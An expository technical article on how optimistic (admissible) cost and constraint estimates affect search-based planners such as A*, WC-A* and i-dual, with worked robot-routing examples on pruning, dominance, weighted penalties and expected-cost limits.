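# Optimistic cost estimates and the risk of exploring unsafe plans in search-based agents

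## How search uses cost estimates, and what a safety limit adds

Heuristic search is a family of methods that find a low-cost sequence of actions from a starting situation to a goal. Routing telephone traffic, laying out a circuit board and steering a robot through a warehouse are all problems of this form. A search-based agent is a program or robot that picks its actions this way. It generates possible plans inside a model of its surroundings, estimates the remaining cost of each unfinished plan, and works first on the plans with the lowest estimated total cost.

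The best-known method is A* (pronounced "A-star"), which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael developed at the Stanford Research Institute. In *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (1968), they proved that A* finds a lowest-cost plan as long as its estimates are optimistic, meaning that they never exceed the true remaining cost.

The proof concerns a single cost that the planner tries to minimize. Many agents have a second cost that must stay within a limit, such as wheel wear or the chance of hitting a person. An optimistic estimate of that second cost makes a dangerous plan look acceptable until the search has followed it far enough to show that it exceeds the limit.

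### The order in which A* expands states

A state describes a situation in as much detail as the planner needs. For a delivery robot, it might be just the robot's position. Each action has a cost and leads from one state to another, called a successor of the first. There are usually too many states to list, so the planner begins with the start state and generates others as it goes. Expanding a state means generating its successors. The frontier is the set of states that the search has generated but not yet expanded.

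For each frontier state $n$, A* keeps two numbers. The first, $g(n)$, is the cost of the cheapest route from the start to $n$ found so far. The second, $h(n)$, is the heuristic, an estimate of the cost from $n$ to the goal. Their sum,

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

estimates the cost of a complete plan that passes through $n$. A* takes the frontier state with the smallest $f$, expands it, adds the successors to the frontier and repeats. It stops when the state it takes is a goal, which can be some time after a goal first appears on the frontier. If it finds a cheaper route to a state that it has already expanded, it puts that state back.

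Suppose a robot can reach a depot by an aisle or across a yard. The aisle takes 2 minutes to enter and 9 to get through, 11 in all. The yard takes 4 minutes to enter and 5 to cross, 9 in all. The planner estimates the remaining time as 4 minutes from the aisle, which is much too low, and 5 from the yard, which is correct. Adding the entry times gives an $f$ of 6 for the aisle and 9 for the yard, so A* expands the aisle first and puts the depot on the frontier at 11 minutes. The yard's $f$ of 9 is still lower, so A* expands it next, reaches the depot at 9 minutes and returns that faster route. The low estimate for the aisle caused one unnecessary expansion.

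An overestimate is worse. If the estimate for the yard had been 8 minutes, its $f$ would have been 12, and A* would have returned the 11-minute plan without exploring the yard.

### Why an optimistic estimate gives a cheapest plan

A heuristic is admissible if $h(n) \le h^*(n)$ at every state, where $h^*(n)$ is the true minimum cost from $n$ to a goal. For road travel, Hart and colleagues used the airline distance, since no road between two cities can be shorter. An estimate of zero everywhere is also admissible, but it gives no information about the remaining cost, so A* expands states purely in order of the cost so far. If the goal lies $x$ units east and $y$ units north, $(x+y)/2$ is quicker to compute than the airline distance and never larger, so A* still finds the shortest route but expands some extra states. The sum $x+y$ can exceed the road distance, so with that estimate A* usually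 finds the shortest route, but not always.

The proof is short. Let $C^*$ be the cost of a cheapest plan, and suppose A* is about to select a goal that it has reached at a higher cost $C$. Nothing remains to pay at a goal, so $h$ is zero there and the goal's $f$ is simply $C$. Now follow a cheapest plan from the start as far as the first state, $n$, that A* has not yet expanded at its lowest possible cost. A* has already expanded everything before $n$ on that plan at the lowest cost, so $n$ is on the frontier and $g(n)$ is exact. Therefore

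$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n) \le g(n) + h^*(n) = C^* < C.$$

A* always selects the node with the smallest $f$, so it would have selected $n$ instead of the higher-cost goal. If every action costs at least some fixed positive amount, the search must also end, because plans beyond a certain length cost more than $C^*$ whatever the estimates are.

This argument uses the bound $h \le h^*$ only at states on a cheapest plan. At other states, the estimate can be far too low and the search will still return a cheapest plan. A dead end is a state with no route to any goal, so its true remaining cost is infinite and every finite estimate is admissible there.

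A stronger condition, consistency, makes the estimates at different states agree with one another. For every action that leads from $m$ to $n$ at cost $c(m,n)$, it requires

$$h(m) \le c(m,n) + h(n).$$

Hart and colleagues illustrate a violation of consistency with a start state whose estimate is 8 and a second state, 6 units away, whose estimate is 1. The first estimate rules out any plan that costs less than 8, yet the planner now estimates the cost of a plan through the second state as 7. Both estimates may be admissible, but the second ignores information that the first contained. If a heuristic $h$ is consistent and zero at the goal, it is admissible, $f$ never falls along a plan, and A* never has to expand a state twice. Hart and colleagues also showed that, apart from the effect of ties, no other algorithm with the same guarantee and no more information can expand fewer states. A*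 still has to expand every state whose true $f$ is below $C^*$, and lower estimates increase the number of such states.

### A second cost with its own estimate

The delivery robot now has a second cost, damage to its wheels, with a limit of 4 units. The aisle does 2 units of damage, all of it after the robot has entered. The yard's broken paving does 6. Time is the objective cost, which the planner tries to minimize, and damage is the constraint cost. A plan is feasible if its true constraint cost is within the limit. The 9-minute plan through the yard is not feasible, so the best feasible plan is the 11-minute one through the aisle.

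Ahmadi, Raith and Jalili (2025), in *Resource Constrained Pathfinding with A*, and Negative Weights*, treat problems of this kind with any number of limited costs. Their planner keeps a separate $g$, $h$ and $f$ for each cost, and the definition of admissible applies to each cost separately. It computes the estimates by searching backwards from the goal once per cost, minimising only that cost. Each estimate is exact on its own, but together they can be too optimistic. For example, from the delivery robot's start, the least possible time is 9 minutes and the least possible damage is 2 units, but no single plan achieves both.

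The planner uses the objective estimate to decide the order in which it expands states. It drops a branch when the damage so far plus the constraint estimate, which predicts the remaining damage, exceeds the limit.

Suppose the damage estimate for the yard is 1 but the true value is 6. The branch looks comfortably feasible and is also fast, so the planner expands it. The planner sees the total of 6 and rejects the plan only when it reaches the depot, where nothing is left to estimate. If instead the estimate for the aisle is 5 but the true value is 2, the planner drops the aisle, rejects the yard on its true total, and wrongly reports that no feasible plan exists.

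An admissible constraint estimate keeps the search from discarding plans that are within the limit. Only the check on the true total rejects plans that exceed it. Trevizan, Thiébaux and colleagues (2016), in *Heuristic Search in Dual Space for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, describe the same asymmetry in i-dual, their planner for actions with uncertain outcomes. If only its objective estimate is too high, i-dual still finds a feasible solution whenever one exists, though perhaps not the best one. If a constraint estimate is too high, it may find none. Any solution it returns respects the limits, however bad the estimates, because by then the solution no longer passes through unexplored states, so its totals include no estimates.

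### Policies, uncertain outcomes and beliefs

So far every action has had one known result, but a real robot's wheels can slip. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (Arief, Akarma and Irfan, 2026) models a warehouse robot that usually moves ahead when told to, but in the standard setting one move in ten takes it into a cell to the side. Because the robot may not end up where it planned to be, it can't rely on a fixed list of actions. It needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state it may reach.

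The usual model is the stochastic shortest path problem. As Schmalz and Trevizan (2025), in *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation*, define it, the problem has a finite set of states, a start, a set of goals, a cost for each action, and a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$. An optimal policy minimises the expected cost of reaching a goal. The least expected cost from $s$, written $V^*(s)$, is zero at a goal and elsewhere satisfies

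$$V^*(s) = \min_a \Big[\, C(a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big].$$

An admissible heuristic is then a lower bound on $V^*$. Because $V^*$ is an average, a single run can cost less than the estimate.

The agent may also be unsure which state it is in. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot in an office building where a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. Such a problem is called partially observable. Because the true state is hidden, the robot's policy chooses actions based on a belief, which gives a probability for each state the robot might be in. In the paper's small example, there are four squares in a row and the third is the goal. The other three look alike, and the robot is equally likely to start on any of them. A move east works nine times in ten and otherwise goes west. After one attempt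 to move east without seeing the goal, the robot's belief over the four squares is 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second such attempt, the probability that it is on the last square rises to 0.736.

### Three kinds of limit

When the outcomes of actions are certain, the natural safety limit applies to the total cost of each plan. For example, an electric car's route must not use more charge than the battery holds.

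When outcomes are uncertain, a planner can instead limit the expected total. Schmalz and Trevizan give the example of minimising time within a money budget that the policy must meet on average, so a single run may exceed it. Trevizan and colleagues explain that planners accept this because a run that can return to an earlier state may loop any number of times, so a strict limit on every run would usually rule out every policy. Averaging also means that the best policy may choose at random. Suppose one policy does 8 units of damage and a slower one does none. Under an expected limit of 4, the planner may toss a coin between them, and half the runs then do twice the permitted damage.

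The third kind limits the probability of failure. In the warehouse of Arief and colleagues, the robot's probability of ending a trip in contact with a moving obstacle must stay within a set budget. Probabilities of survival multiply along a route, but their logarithms add. If each step $i$ carries an independent chance $p_i$ of contact, keeping the total chance below $\Delta$ amounts to

$$\sum_i -\log(1-p_i) \le -\log(1-\Delta),$$

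which is an ordinary limit on a sum. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, apply the idea of two estimates to this kind of limit. Their planner has one estimate for how well a policy will perform and a separate, admissible one for its execution risk, the probability that following the policy from a given point leads to a forbidden state.

The choice between these limits can matter more than the quality of any estimate. A policy that does no damage in nine runs out of ten and 20 units in the tenth has an expected damage of 2. It meets a limit of 4 on expected damage but violates a limit of 4 on every run. Whether it meets a probability limit depends on whether that limit allows one bad run in ten.

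Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give a more troubling case. A rover can take tunnel A, which offers a higher reward but has an even chance of being rocky, or tunnel B, which is certainly clear. Rocks cause 10 units of wheel damage, and the expected total may not exceed 5. The rover first gets a reading of tunnel A that is right 80% of the time. If the reading is "rocky", the expected damage in tunnel A rises to 8, but the rover still enters under the optimal policy. If the reading is "clear", the expected damage falls to 2. The two readings are equally likely, so the average at the outset is exactly 5, which meets the limit. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction" and trace it to the way the limit is defined in the problem. A planner with perfect estimates would do the same. They propose applying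 the limit again at every belief the rover may reach.

### Expanding, returning and carrying out a plan

"Exploring an unsafe plan" can mean that the planner expands the plan, generating its states inside the model, that the planner returns the plan as its answer, or that the agent carries it out. With the low damage estimate, the delivery robot's planner expanded the yard plan and then rejected it, so the robot never carried it out. A planner that skipped the final check would have returned the yard plan, but the wheels could not have been damaged until the robot drove onto the paving.

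When the model is separate from the world, expanding a plan uses only computation. This is true of A* in its original form, which finishes planning before the agent acts. For such an algorithm, *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution* counts the time until the agent reaches its goal as planning time plus execution time. If the robot spends an hour expanding plans through the yard, it arrives an hour later, but the search doesn't damage its wheels.

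Some agents start acting before they finish searching. Koenig's *Agent-Centered Search* (2001) contrasts this interleaving of planning and execution with planning first and acting afterwards. Web agents can be built either way. *WebSynthesis* (2025) grows its search tree inside a learned model that predicts the next page, so exploring a bad branch doesn't change the real site. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) covers search on live pages and criticises earlier tree-search methods for assuming that the agent can undo every action. If an agent can see what follows a "confirm order" button only by pressing it, it has to place the order to explore that branch.

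## Discarding plans that would break a limit

A planner that searches inside a model can reject a dangerous plan at any point before the agent acts, and rejecting it sooner wastes less computation. The test for rejecting a plan is easiest to state when each action has one known result and a known cost.

### The pruning rule and its proof

Let $n$ be the end of an unfinished plan, $g_c(n)$ the constraint cost of that plan so far, $h_c(n)$ the estimate of the constraint cost still to come, and $L$ the limit. The planner prunes the branch, meaning that it discards it and never expands it, if

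$$g_c(n) + h_c(n) > L.$$

With an admissible estimate, this rule never discards a feasible plan. Let $h_c^*(n)$ be the least constraint cost of any route from $n$ to the goal, so that $h_c(n) \le h_c^*(n)$. Every complete plan that continues from $n$ has a constraint cost of at least

$$g_c(n) + h_c^*(n) \ge g_c(n) + h_c(n) > L,$$

so none of them is feasible. Ahmadi and colleagues prove the same for any number of limits, where a single estimate over its limit is enough to discard the branch.

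Their planner applies a similar test to the objective cost. Once it has found a feasible plan, it can drop every branch with a higher estimated objective cost. As *Cost-driven prunings for iterative solving of constrained routing problem with SRLG-disjoint protection* (2025) points out for routing under a delay limit, pruning by the limit is deterministic, while pruning by objective cost depends on how the search proceeds and on the cost of the first feasible path it finds.

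A branch that passes the test may still have no feasible completion. Suppose an agent can take either of two routes and the hazard limit is 3.

| Route | Time to enter | Time after that | Hazard to enter | Hazard after that | Total time | Total hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 2 |

Only B is feasible. If the time estimates are exact, $f$ is 4 for A and 7 for B, so the planner considers A first. If the hazard estimate at A is 0 or 1, the total in the test is 1 or 2, so the planner keeps A. It then expands A, reaches the goal with a hazard of 5, rejects that plan and moves on to B.

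With the exact estimate of 4, the total at A is 5, so the planner prunes A. Any estimate above 2 would also have led it to prune A, because only 2 units of the limit remain once the agent has entered. An estimate can therefore be quite inaccurate and still rule out an unsafe plan, provided that it exceeds the slack, $L - g_c(n)$. The slack is largest near the start of a plan, when little hazard has built up, so a low estimate lets more unsafe plans through there than anywhere else.

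An overestimate at B does more harm, as with the delivery robot's aisle. If the planner estimates the remaining hazard there as 3 instead of 1, the total is 4, so the planner prunes the only feasible route.

### Pruned, certified and undecided branches

A lower bound can rule out a branch but can't show that it is safe. To show that, the planner needs a pessimistic estimate $u_c(n)$ that is never below the remaining constraint cost of at least one plan the agent could follow. If $g_c(n) + u_c(n) \le L$, at least one completion is feasible. For example, an upper bound of 2 at B gives a total of 3, which is within the limit, so B has a feasible completion even though the bound overestimates the true remaining hazard of 1.

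Since $h_c(n) \le h_c^*(n) \le u_c(n)$, the two bounds together sort every branch into one of three groups:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{pruned:} \quad & g_c(n) + h_c(n) > L \\
\text{certified:} \quad & g_c(n) + u_c(n) \le L \\
\text{undecided:} \quad & g_c(n) + h_c(n) \le L < g_c(n) + u_c(n)
\end{aligned}
$$

Route A is undecided because its lower bound is 1 and it has no known upper bound. The planner can decide it by expanding A or computing better bounds.

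A certificate covers only one completion. If B also had a shortcut to the goal with a hazard of 6, the certificate for B would still be correct, but the shortcut would break the limit. A planner that keeps searching beyond B therefore has to repeat the test for each successor, and it should store the completion that the upper bound came from.

If both bounds are exact and there is only one limit, no branch stays undecided. With several limits, even exact lower bounds can fail to rule out a branch that has no feasible plan. Suppose a state has two possible continuations, and hazard and noise are each limited to 3 units. One continuation adds 4 units of hazard and no noise, and the other adds 4 units of noise and no hazard. The least remaining hazard and the least remaining noise are both zero, so the state passes both tests, but each continuation breaks one of the limits.

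### When optimism leads the search into hazardous branches

Let $T^*$ be the time of the quickest feasible plan. A planner that orders its frontier by estimated time alone will expand a frontier state $n$ with no feasible completion whenever

$$g_c(n) + h_c(n) \le L < g_c(n) + h_c^*(n) \quad \text{and} \quad f(n) < T^*.$$

The first condition means the hazard estimate is too loose to reveal the violation. The second means the branch looks quicker than the best feasible plan, so the planner expands it first. In the example, $T^*$ is 7 and $f$ at A is 4. If A took 9 minutes in all, the same hazard estimate would do no harm, because the planner would return B's plan without expanding A.

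The quick branch is normally also the hazardous one. A limit only makes a difference when the quickest plan breaks it, because otherwise the planner could return that plan. A search order that ignores hazard favours the quicker plans that break the limit.

The planner can address the problem by tightening the hazard bounds or by factoring hazard into the order in which it explores plans. Researchers have put the most effort into tightening the bounds.

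### Tighter bounds: WC-A* and its successors

The weight-constrained shortest path problem is to find the lowest-cost path whose total weight stays within a limit. The weight can be any constrained cost. *Bounded-Suboptimal Weight-Constrained Shortest-Path Search via Efficient Representation of Paths* (Zhang, Salzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a cyclist who wants the fastest route with a limited amount of climbing. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

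*Enhanced Methods for the Weight Constrained Shortest Path Problem* (Ahmadi, Tack and colleagues, 2022) solves this problem with an algorithm called WC-A*. Before the main search, WC-A* searches backwards from the goal twice, first to find the lightest route from each state and then to find the lowest-cost route. These searches give exact lower bounds on the remaining weight and cost, and they also give upper bounds with almost no extra computation. The cost of the lightest route is an upper bound on the remaining cost, and the weight of the lowest-cost route is an upper bound on the remaining weight.

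The main search then works forward from the start:

1. WC-A* takes the unfinished plan with the lowest estimated cost and stops if that estimate is above the cost of the best feasible plan so far.
2. It joins the unfinished plan to the cheapest completion. If the combined weight is within the limit, it records the result as a solution.
3. If the combined weight is too high, it tries the lightest completion instead. This one is always within the limit, because the branch has already passed the pruning test with an exact bound, and its cost puts a ceiling on what the planner still has to consider.
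4. It expands the unfinished plan and prunes each successor whose weight so far plus lower bound exceeds the limit.

When the second step succeeds, the search is nearly over, because the plan just recorded costs exactly what the planner estimated and no other branch on the frontier has a lower estimate.

In the paper's worked example, the weight limit is 6 and the start has three successors. The successor with the lowest estimated cost, 3, leads only to plans that weigh at least 7, so WC-A* prunes it immediately, just as the exact estimate pruned route A. The cheapest completion through the next successor has cost 5 and weight 5, and WC-A* records it. No plan through the third can cost less than 6, so the search ends after expanding only the start.

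Bounds that are each exact can still be too optimistic together, as the delivery robot's were. This happens to NWRCA*, a 2025 planner by Ahmadi and colleagues, in an example with two resources, each limited to 3. Costs in the example can be negative, as when an electric car recovers energy. One state has an estimated total cost of −1 and an estimated use of 3 for the second resource, which is within the limit, so the planner keeps the state and expands it first. But the two estimates come from different routes. The direct route costs −1 but uses 4 units of that resource, while a detour uses 3 units but costs 3. The planner discards the direct route, and the detour doesn't help because the search soon finds a feasible plan that costs 2.

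A planner can reduce this effect by removing states that no plan can pass through without breaking a limit, before it computes the remaining estimates. In _Resource Constrained Pathfinding with Enhanced Bidirectional A\* Search_, Ahmadi, Raith and colleagues (2024) compute the least use of each resource from the start to a state and from that state to the goal. If the sum exceeds the limit, they remove the state from the map. Route A would fail this check because the hazard is 1 before it and 4 after it, a total of 5. Removing A raises the least time from the start to the goal from 4 to 7, so the time estimate now reflects the hazard limit as well. One application they mention is finding the quickest path for a drone whose total noise must stay below an allowed level.

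The planner can also keep improving its bounds while it searches. The bidirectional algorithm in "Weight constrained path finding with bidirectional A*" does this, and its two tuning methods can significantly reduce the number of expansions.

All these methods depend on searching backwards from the goal, which isn't always practical. In their paper on WC-A*, Ahmadi and colleagues note that searching backwards for an electric car's route would mean starting from the battery level on arrival, which is unknown until the trip is planned. In such problems the hazard bounds may have to stay loose.

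### Dominance between unfinished plans

A limit also changes which unfinished plans the planner can safely discard. When minimizing time, ordinary A* keeps only the fastest known route to each state. Suppose a second route into B takes 1 minute instead of 2 but has a hazard of 3 instead of 1. Ordinary A* would keep the faster route and discard the other. The total hazard would then be 4, which breaks the limit, and the planner would have discarded its only feasible plan even without a bad estimate.

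A planner with a limit therefore compares plans on both time and hazard. One unfinished plan dominates another if both end at the same state and the first has taken no more time and built up no more hazard. Any route that completes the second plan also completes the first, and the result is at least as quick and as safe, so the planner loses nothing by discarding the second. This comparison uses only the costs accumulated so far, so it works even where the hazard estimate is poor.

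WC-A* needs very little computation for this comparison. It takes unfinished plans in order of estimated total cost, and all plans that end at the same state share the same estimate of the remaining cost. If that estimate is consistent, each plan WC-A* takes at a state costs at least as much as the earlier ones it took there. WC-A* therefore stores only the lowest weight with which it has expanded that state, and it discards any later plan that isn't lighter.

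However, neither a quick, hazardous plan nor a slow, safe one dominates the other, so the planner has to keep both. The number of plans it keeps at each state can grow exponentially with the size of the map, and several recent algorithms save time by merging or dropping some of them. The effect on safety depends on which cost the resulting error affects.

The WC-A*pex algorithm of Zhang and colleagues allows error only in the cost. It merges unfinished plans that have similar costs and end at the same state, always keeping the lightest. The plan it returns costs at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the minimum, where the user chooses $\varepsilon$, and never exceeds the weight limit. *Approximate multi-objective search* (2026), a later article by Zhang, Salzman and colleagues on the same family of methods, mentions the transport of hazardous material, where a planner balances the length of each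 street against the number of residents an accident would expose.

*A Deterministic Near-Linear Time Approximation Algorithm for Restricted Shortest Paths* (Ashvinkumar, 2026) presents an algorithm that allows error in both costs. Its running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the map, but the plan's hazard may be up to $1+\varepsilon$ times the limit. With a hazard limit of 3 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the hazard could reach 3.3. A user could set the limit to 3/1.1, or about 2.73, so that every plan returned meets the real limit, but the algorithm might then miss a feasible plan whose hazard lies between 2.73 and 3.

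*APULSE* (Soares and Grilo, 2025) reverses the roles of the two costs. It plans routes for an unmanned ground vehicle that has to cross hostile terrain at the lowest possible risk within a time limit. APULSE divides time into intervals and, for each location and interval, keeps only the arrival with the lowest risk so far. It may drop a plan that arrives slightly earlier at slightly more risk, even if the time saved would have allowed a much safer road later. APULSE still enforces the time limit exactly, but the solution it finds can be riskier than necessary.

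### Adding hazard to the search order

Many planners minimise time plus $\lambda$ times hazard, where $\lambda$ is a fixed penalty weight, instead of setting a separate limit on hazard. Route A then scores $4 + 5\lambda$ and route B scores $7 + 2\lambda$, so the planner chooses B when $\lambda$ exceeds 1.

That calculation assumes exact hazard estimates. If the planner estimates the remaining hazard as 1 on both routes, A appears to score $4 + 2\lambda$, which is below B's score at every weight, so the planner still expands A first. It finds A's true score of $4 + 5\lambda$ only when it reaches the goal through A. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the planner then switches to B, so the penalty corrects its final choice but doesn't prevent it from expanding A first.

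A weight that works in one problem can also fail in the next. If A's total hazard were 3.5 instead of 5, A would still break the limit, but the planner would rank B first only for weights above 2. With a weight of 1.5, which was high enough before, a planner without a hard limit would return A. Ashvinkumar reaches a similar conclusion for a method that divides each cost by its budget and minimises a weighted sum. Changing the weights to tighten the guarantee on one cost loosens it on the other. To guarantee that a plan exceeds the limit by at most 10%, the user would have to accept that it could be up to about 11 times as long as the best one.

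A weighted sum cannot select some good plans, whatever the weight. Suppose there is also a route C with a time of 6.5 and a hazard of 3. It meets the limit and is quicker than B, so it becomes the best feasible plan. But C needs a weight above 1.25 to beat A and below 0.5 to beat B, so no fixed weight selects it. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search* (Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result. If each plan is plotted as a point, with one cost on each axis, a weighted sum can only find plans on the outer edge of the convex shape around those points, and it misses useful compromises inside it. Minimising the larger of the two weighted costs can find every such compromise, but that problem is NP-hard on a graph. Planners can also adjust the weight as they search, which is a common approach when outcomes are uncertain.

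It is better to let the penalty influence the order of the search and still use the hard limit to restrict which plans the planner may return. Focal search is one way to do this. As *Probabilistic Focal Search* (2026) describes the method, the planner finds the lowest admissible $f$ on the frontier, $f_{\min}$, and may expand any state with $f(n) \le w f_{\min}$, where $w \ge 1$. It chooses among these states by a second score, which doesn't have to be admissible. For a hazard-limited agent, that score could be a realistic estimate of the total hazard.

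In the example, B becomes eligible once $w$ is at least 1.75, since $1.75 \times 4 = 7$. If the planner correctly estimates that A is the more hazardous route, it expands B first and can return B's plan without expanding A. A wrong estimate may lead it to expand the wrong branch, but it never discards a plan because of the estimate. The guarantee on time is weaker, however, since the plan may take up to 1.75 times as long as the best feasible one.

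### Murphy and Newman's case against admissible estimates

An admissible estimate looks least attractive when the planner is unsure of the costs themselves. In *Risky Planning*, Murphy and Newman (2011) plan robot routes over maps derived from aerial images, where the cost of crossing each patch of ground is a probability distribution. They compare two states on the frontier, one with a lower average cost and one with a higher average but a spread wide enough to leave a small chance that its cost is lower. The first seems the sensible one to expand, but a planner using an admissible estimate has to expand the second because of that small chance.

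Their alternative is R$\delta$*, an algorithm Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s. It treats the estimate as a distribution and lets the user choose an acceptable risk $\delta$. The search stops at a plan of cost $C$ once no state left on the frontier has a risk above $\delta$ of leading to a lower-cost one. "Risk" here means the chance of returning a longer path than necessary, or the expected extra length, rather than physical danger.

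Murphy and Newman tested the method on simulated terrain with 60 pairs of start and goal points, drawing 50 sets of costs for each pair. When they used the average as the estimate, the planner found the shortest path about half the time and expanded 27% as many cells as A* with straight-line distances. Its paths were on average 0.2% longer than the shortest. With an estimate two standard deviations below the average, it found the shortest path 96% of the time but expanded 95% as many cells as A*. The more cautious settings also took longer to run than A* because the estimates were slower to compute.

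The argument applies to hazard. Suppose the planner's only information is that the remaining hazard at A is between 1 and 7. The admissible estimate is 1, so the planner keeps A because it has so little information about the hazard there. If it used the midpoint of 4 instead, it would prune A immediately.

The remedy is harder to apply when testing plans against a limit. Murphy and Newman accept an occasional overestimate because it makes the path only slightly longer, but in a limit test an overestimate can make the planner discard every feasible plan. If the remaining hazard at B were between 1 and 5, a planner using the midpoint, 3, would prune B even if the true value were 1. It seems wiser to use the average to order the search and keep the lower bound for pruning.

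### What optimism costs when the search finishes

The main defence of optimistic constraint estimates is that they waste computation but don't make the returned plan less safe. At the goal nothing remains to estimate, so $h_c$ is zero and the pruning test compares the plan's full constraint cost with the limit. A plan that breaks the limit fails this test, however low the earlier estimates were. Because the estimates are admissible, the planner also doesn't discard the best feasible plan along the way. In the example, the loose estimate at A caused one unnecessary expansion, but the planner still returned B, as it would have with perfect estimates.

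This defence is sound only if the cost model is right. The planner corrects a low estimate of A's remaining hazard when it expands A, because it replaces the estimate with the recorded cost. But suppose the recorded cost is wrong, and the model gives A's second stage a hazard of 1 instead of 4. A's total then comes to 2, so A passes the final test and the planner returns it as the quickest plan. Following that plan exposes the agent to a total hazard of 5.

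The search also has to finish before the agent commits to route A, and on large maps that can take too long. Ahmadi and colleagues cite a comparison in which Pulse, an earlier exact algorithm, failed to solve 28% of a set of large problems within two days. WC-A* finds the lightest plan in its first backward search, so the agent can fall back on that plan if the rest of the search takes too long. The lightest plan stays within the limit if any plan does.

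## Planning when outcomes are uncertain

The pruning rule of the last section compares one branch at a time with the limit. That doesn't work when actions have several possible outcomes, because the limit then applies to a whole policy, which can lead down many branches. A policy can include a badly damaging branch and stay within the limit if the robot rarely ends up there or does little damage everywhere else. Trevizan and colleagues point out that two actions may even lead to the same state, one within the limit and the other not, so the planner can't simply discard the state. It has to add up the constraint cost of the whole policy, including the parts it has only estimated.

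### Expected costs as a flow

Their planner, i-dual, does this with occupation measures. The occupation measure $x_{s,a}$ is the expected number of times that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. If a robot keeps trying to cross a gap until it succeeds, and each attempt works half the time, it makes two attempts on average, so the occupation measure of that attempt is 2. The expected total of any cost $C_j$ is then a simple sum:

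$$\sum_{s,a} x_{s,a}\, C_j(s,a).$$

The numbers must describe a policy that the agent could really follow. Picture one unit of water entering at the start state and draining out at the goals. The amounts that leave and enter a state are

$$\text{out}(s) = \sum_a x_{s,a}, \qquad \text{in}(s) = \sum_{s',a'} x_{s',a'}\, P(s \mid s',a').$$

At the start state, $\text{out}(s)$ must exceed $\text{in}(s)$ by exactly 1. At every other state except the goals, the two must be equal, and the amounts entering the goals must add up to 1. The planner looks for occupation measures that satisfy these conditions, keep the expected total of each constraint cost within its limit and minimize the expected objective cost.

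This is a linear program because the objective and all the conditions are weighted sums of the unknowns, and standard solvers can handle very large linear programs. The solution directly gives the policy, in which the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x_{s,a}/\text{out}(s)$. A planner that worked with the expected remaining cost at each state would need a separate set of values for each cost, all for the same policy. It would have to multiply unknown action probabilities by unknown costs, which makes the problem far harder to solve.

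Dead ends need special treatment because an agent that enters one can never reach a goal. i-dual adds an exit from each dead end, with a fixed penalty that counts toward the objective and every limited cost. The size of this penalty affects how often a policy can reach a dead end. Trevizan and colleagues used 1000 in their experiments. If expected damage is limited to 4 units, that penalty keeps the chance of reaching a dead end to at most 0.4%, while a penalty of 10 would allow a chance of up to 40%.

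### How i-dual builds its policy

A linear program over every reachable state can be enormous, even if a good policy visits only a few of them. i-dual therefore begins with the start state and adds others as needed. It treats each frontier state as an artificial goal. Flow that ends there incurs the estimated remaining cost from that state, with one estimate for the objective and one for each limited cost. i-dual solves the linear program for this partial problem, finds the frontier states that the resulting policy can reach, and expands all of them. It repeats these steps with the larger program until the policy reaches no frontier state.

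The delivery robot shows how this works. The yard takes 9 minutes and does 6 units of damage, the aisle takes 11 minutes and does 2, and the limit of 4 now applies to the average. Assume that the time estimates are exact and so is the damage estimate for the aisle, but the damage estimate for the yard is 1. After i-dual has expanded the start, both routes are on the frontier. The yard looks quicker and well within the limit, so the linear program sends all the water there. i-dual expands the yard and finds the true damage of 6. If $y$ is the share of runs through the yard, the limit now requires

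$$6y + 2(1-y) \le 4,$$

so $y$ can be at most one half. The new policy uses each route half the time. It still reaches the aisle, which is on the frontier, so i-dual expands that too. Nothing changes, because the aisle's estimates were exact, and i-dual returns the policy. The average damage is 4 and the average time is 10 minutes.

Because of the low estimate, the first version of the policy always sent the robot through the yard. Expanding the yard corrected this. The robot will still drive through the yard on half its runs because the limit applies to the average across runs, but perfect estimates would have given the same policy.

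Any policy that i-dual returns is feasible, however bad the estimates, because the search ends only when the policy no longer reaches a frontier state. Optimality also requires all the estimates to be admissible, meaning that they never exceed the true costs. If a feasible policy for the full problem is cut off at the current frontier and admissible estimates replace its remaining costs, it still meets the limits in i-dual's partial problem, and its total cost does not rise. The best solution to the partial problem therefore never costs more than the best policy for the full one. When that solution no longer reaches the frontier, it is itself a policy for the full problem, so it is optimal.

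A constraint estimate that is too high can still make the search miss every feasible policy, even when policies can mix routes. If the damage estimate for the aisle were 5, the two options would appear to cause 6 and 5 units of damage once i-dual had expanded the yard. Any mixture of them would average more than the limit of 4, so the linear program would have no solution.

Trevizan and colleagues also tried inadmissible estimates. These often made i-dual run faster, partly because it rejected infeasible policies earlier, but it risked rejecting feasible ones too.

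### Estimates that assume good luck

Admissible estimates for these problems have usually been very low. *Occupation Measure Heuristics for Probabilistic Planning* (Trevizan, Thiébaux and Haslum, 2017) describes how planners normally obtain them. The planner splits each uncertain action into deterministic actions, one for each possible outcome, and chooses freely among them. In effect, this replaces the average over outcomes with the best outcome. The simplified problem is still hard, so the planner relaxes it further with a standard method for problems without uncertainty. The result is a lower bound on the true expected cost, but it ignores the probabilities of the outcomes.

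If an action has a 0.2 chance of doing one unit of damage and a route requires the agent to perform it three times, the true expected damage is $3 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. With a limit of 0.5 on expected damage, a policy that always takes this route is infeasible. The relaxed problem contains two versions of the action, one that does the damage and one that doesn't. The planner picks the harmless version three times and estimates the damage as 0.

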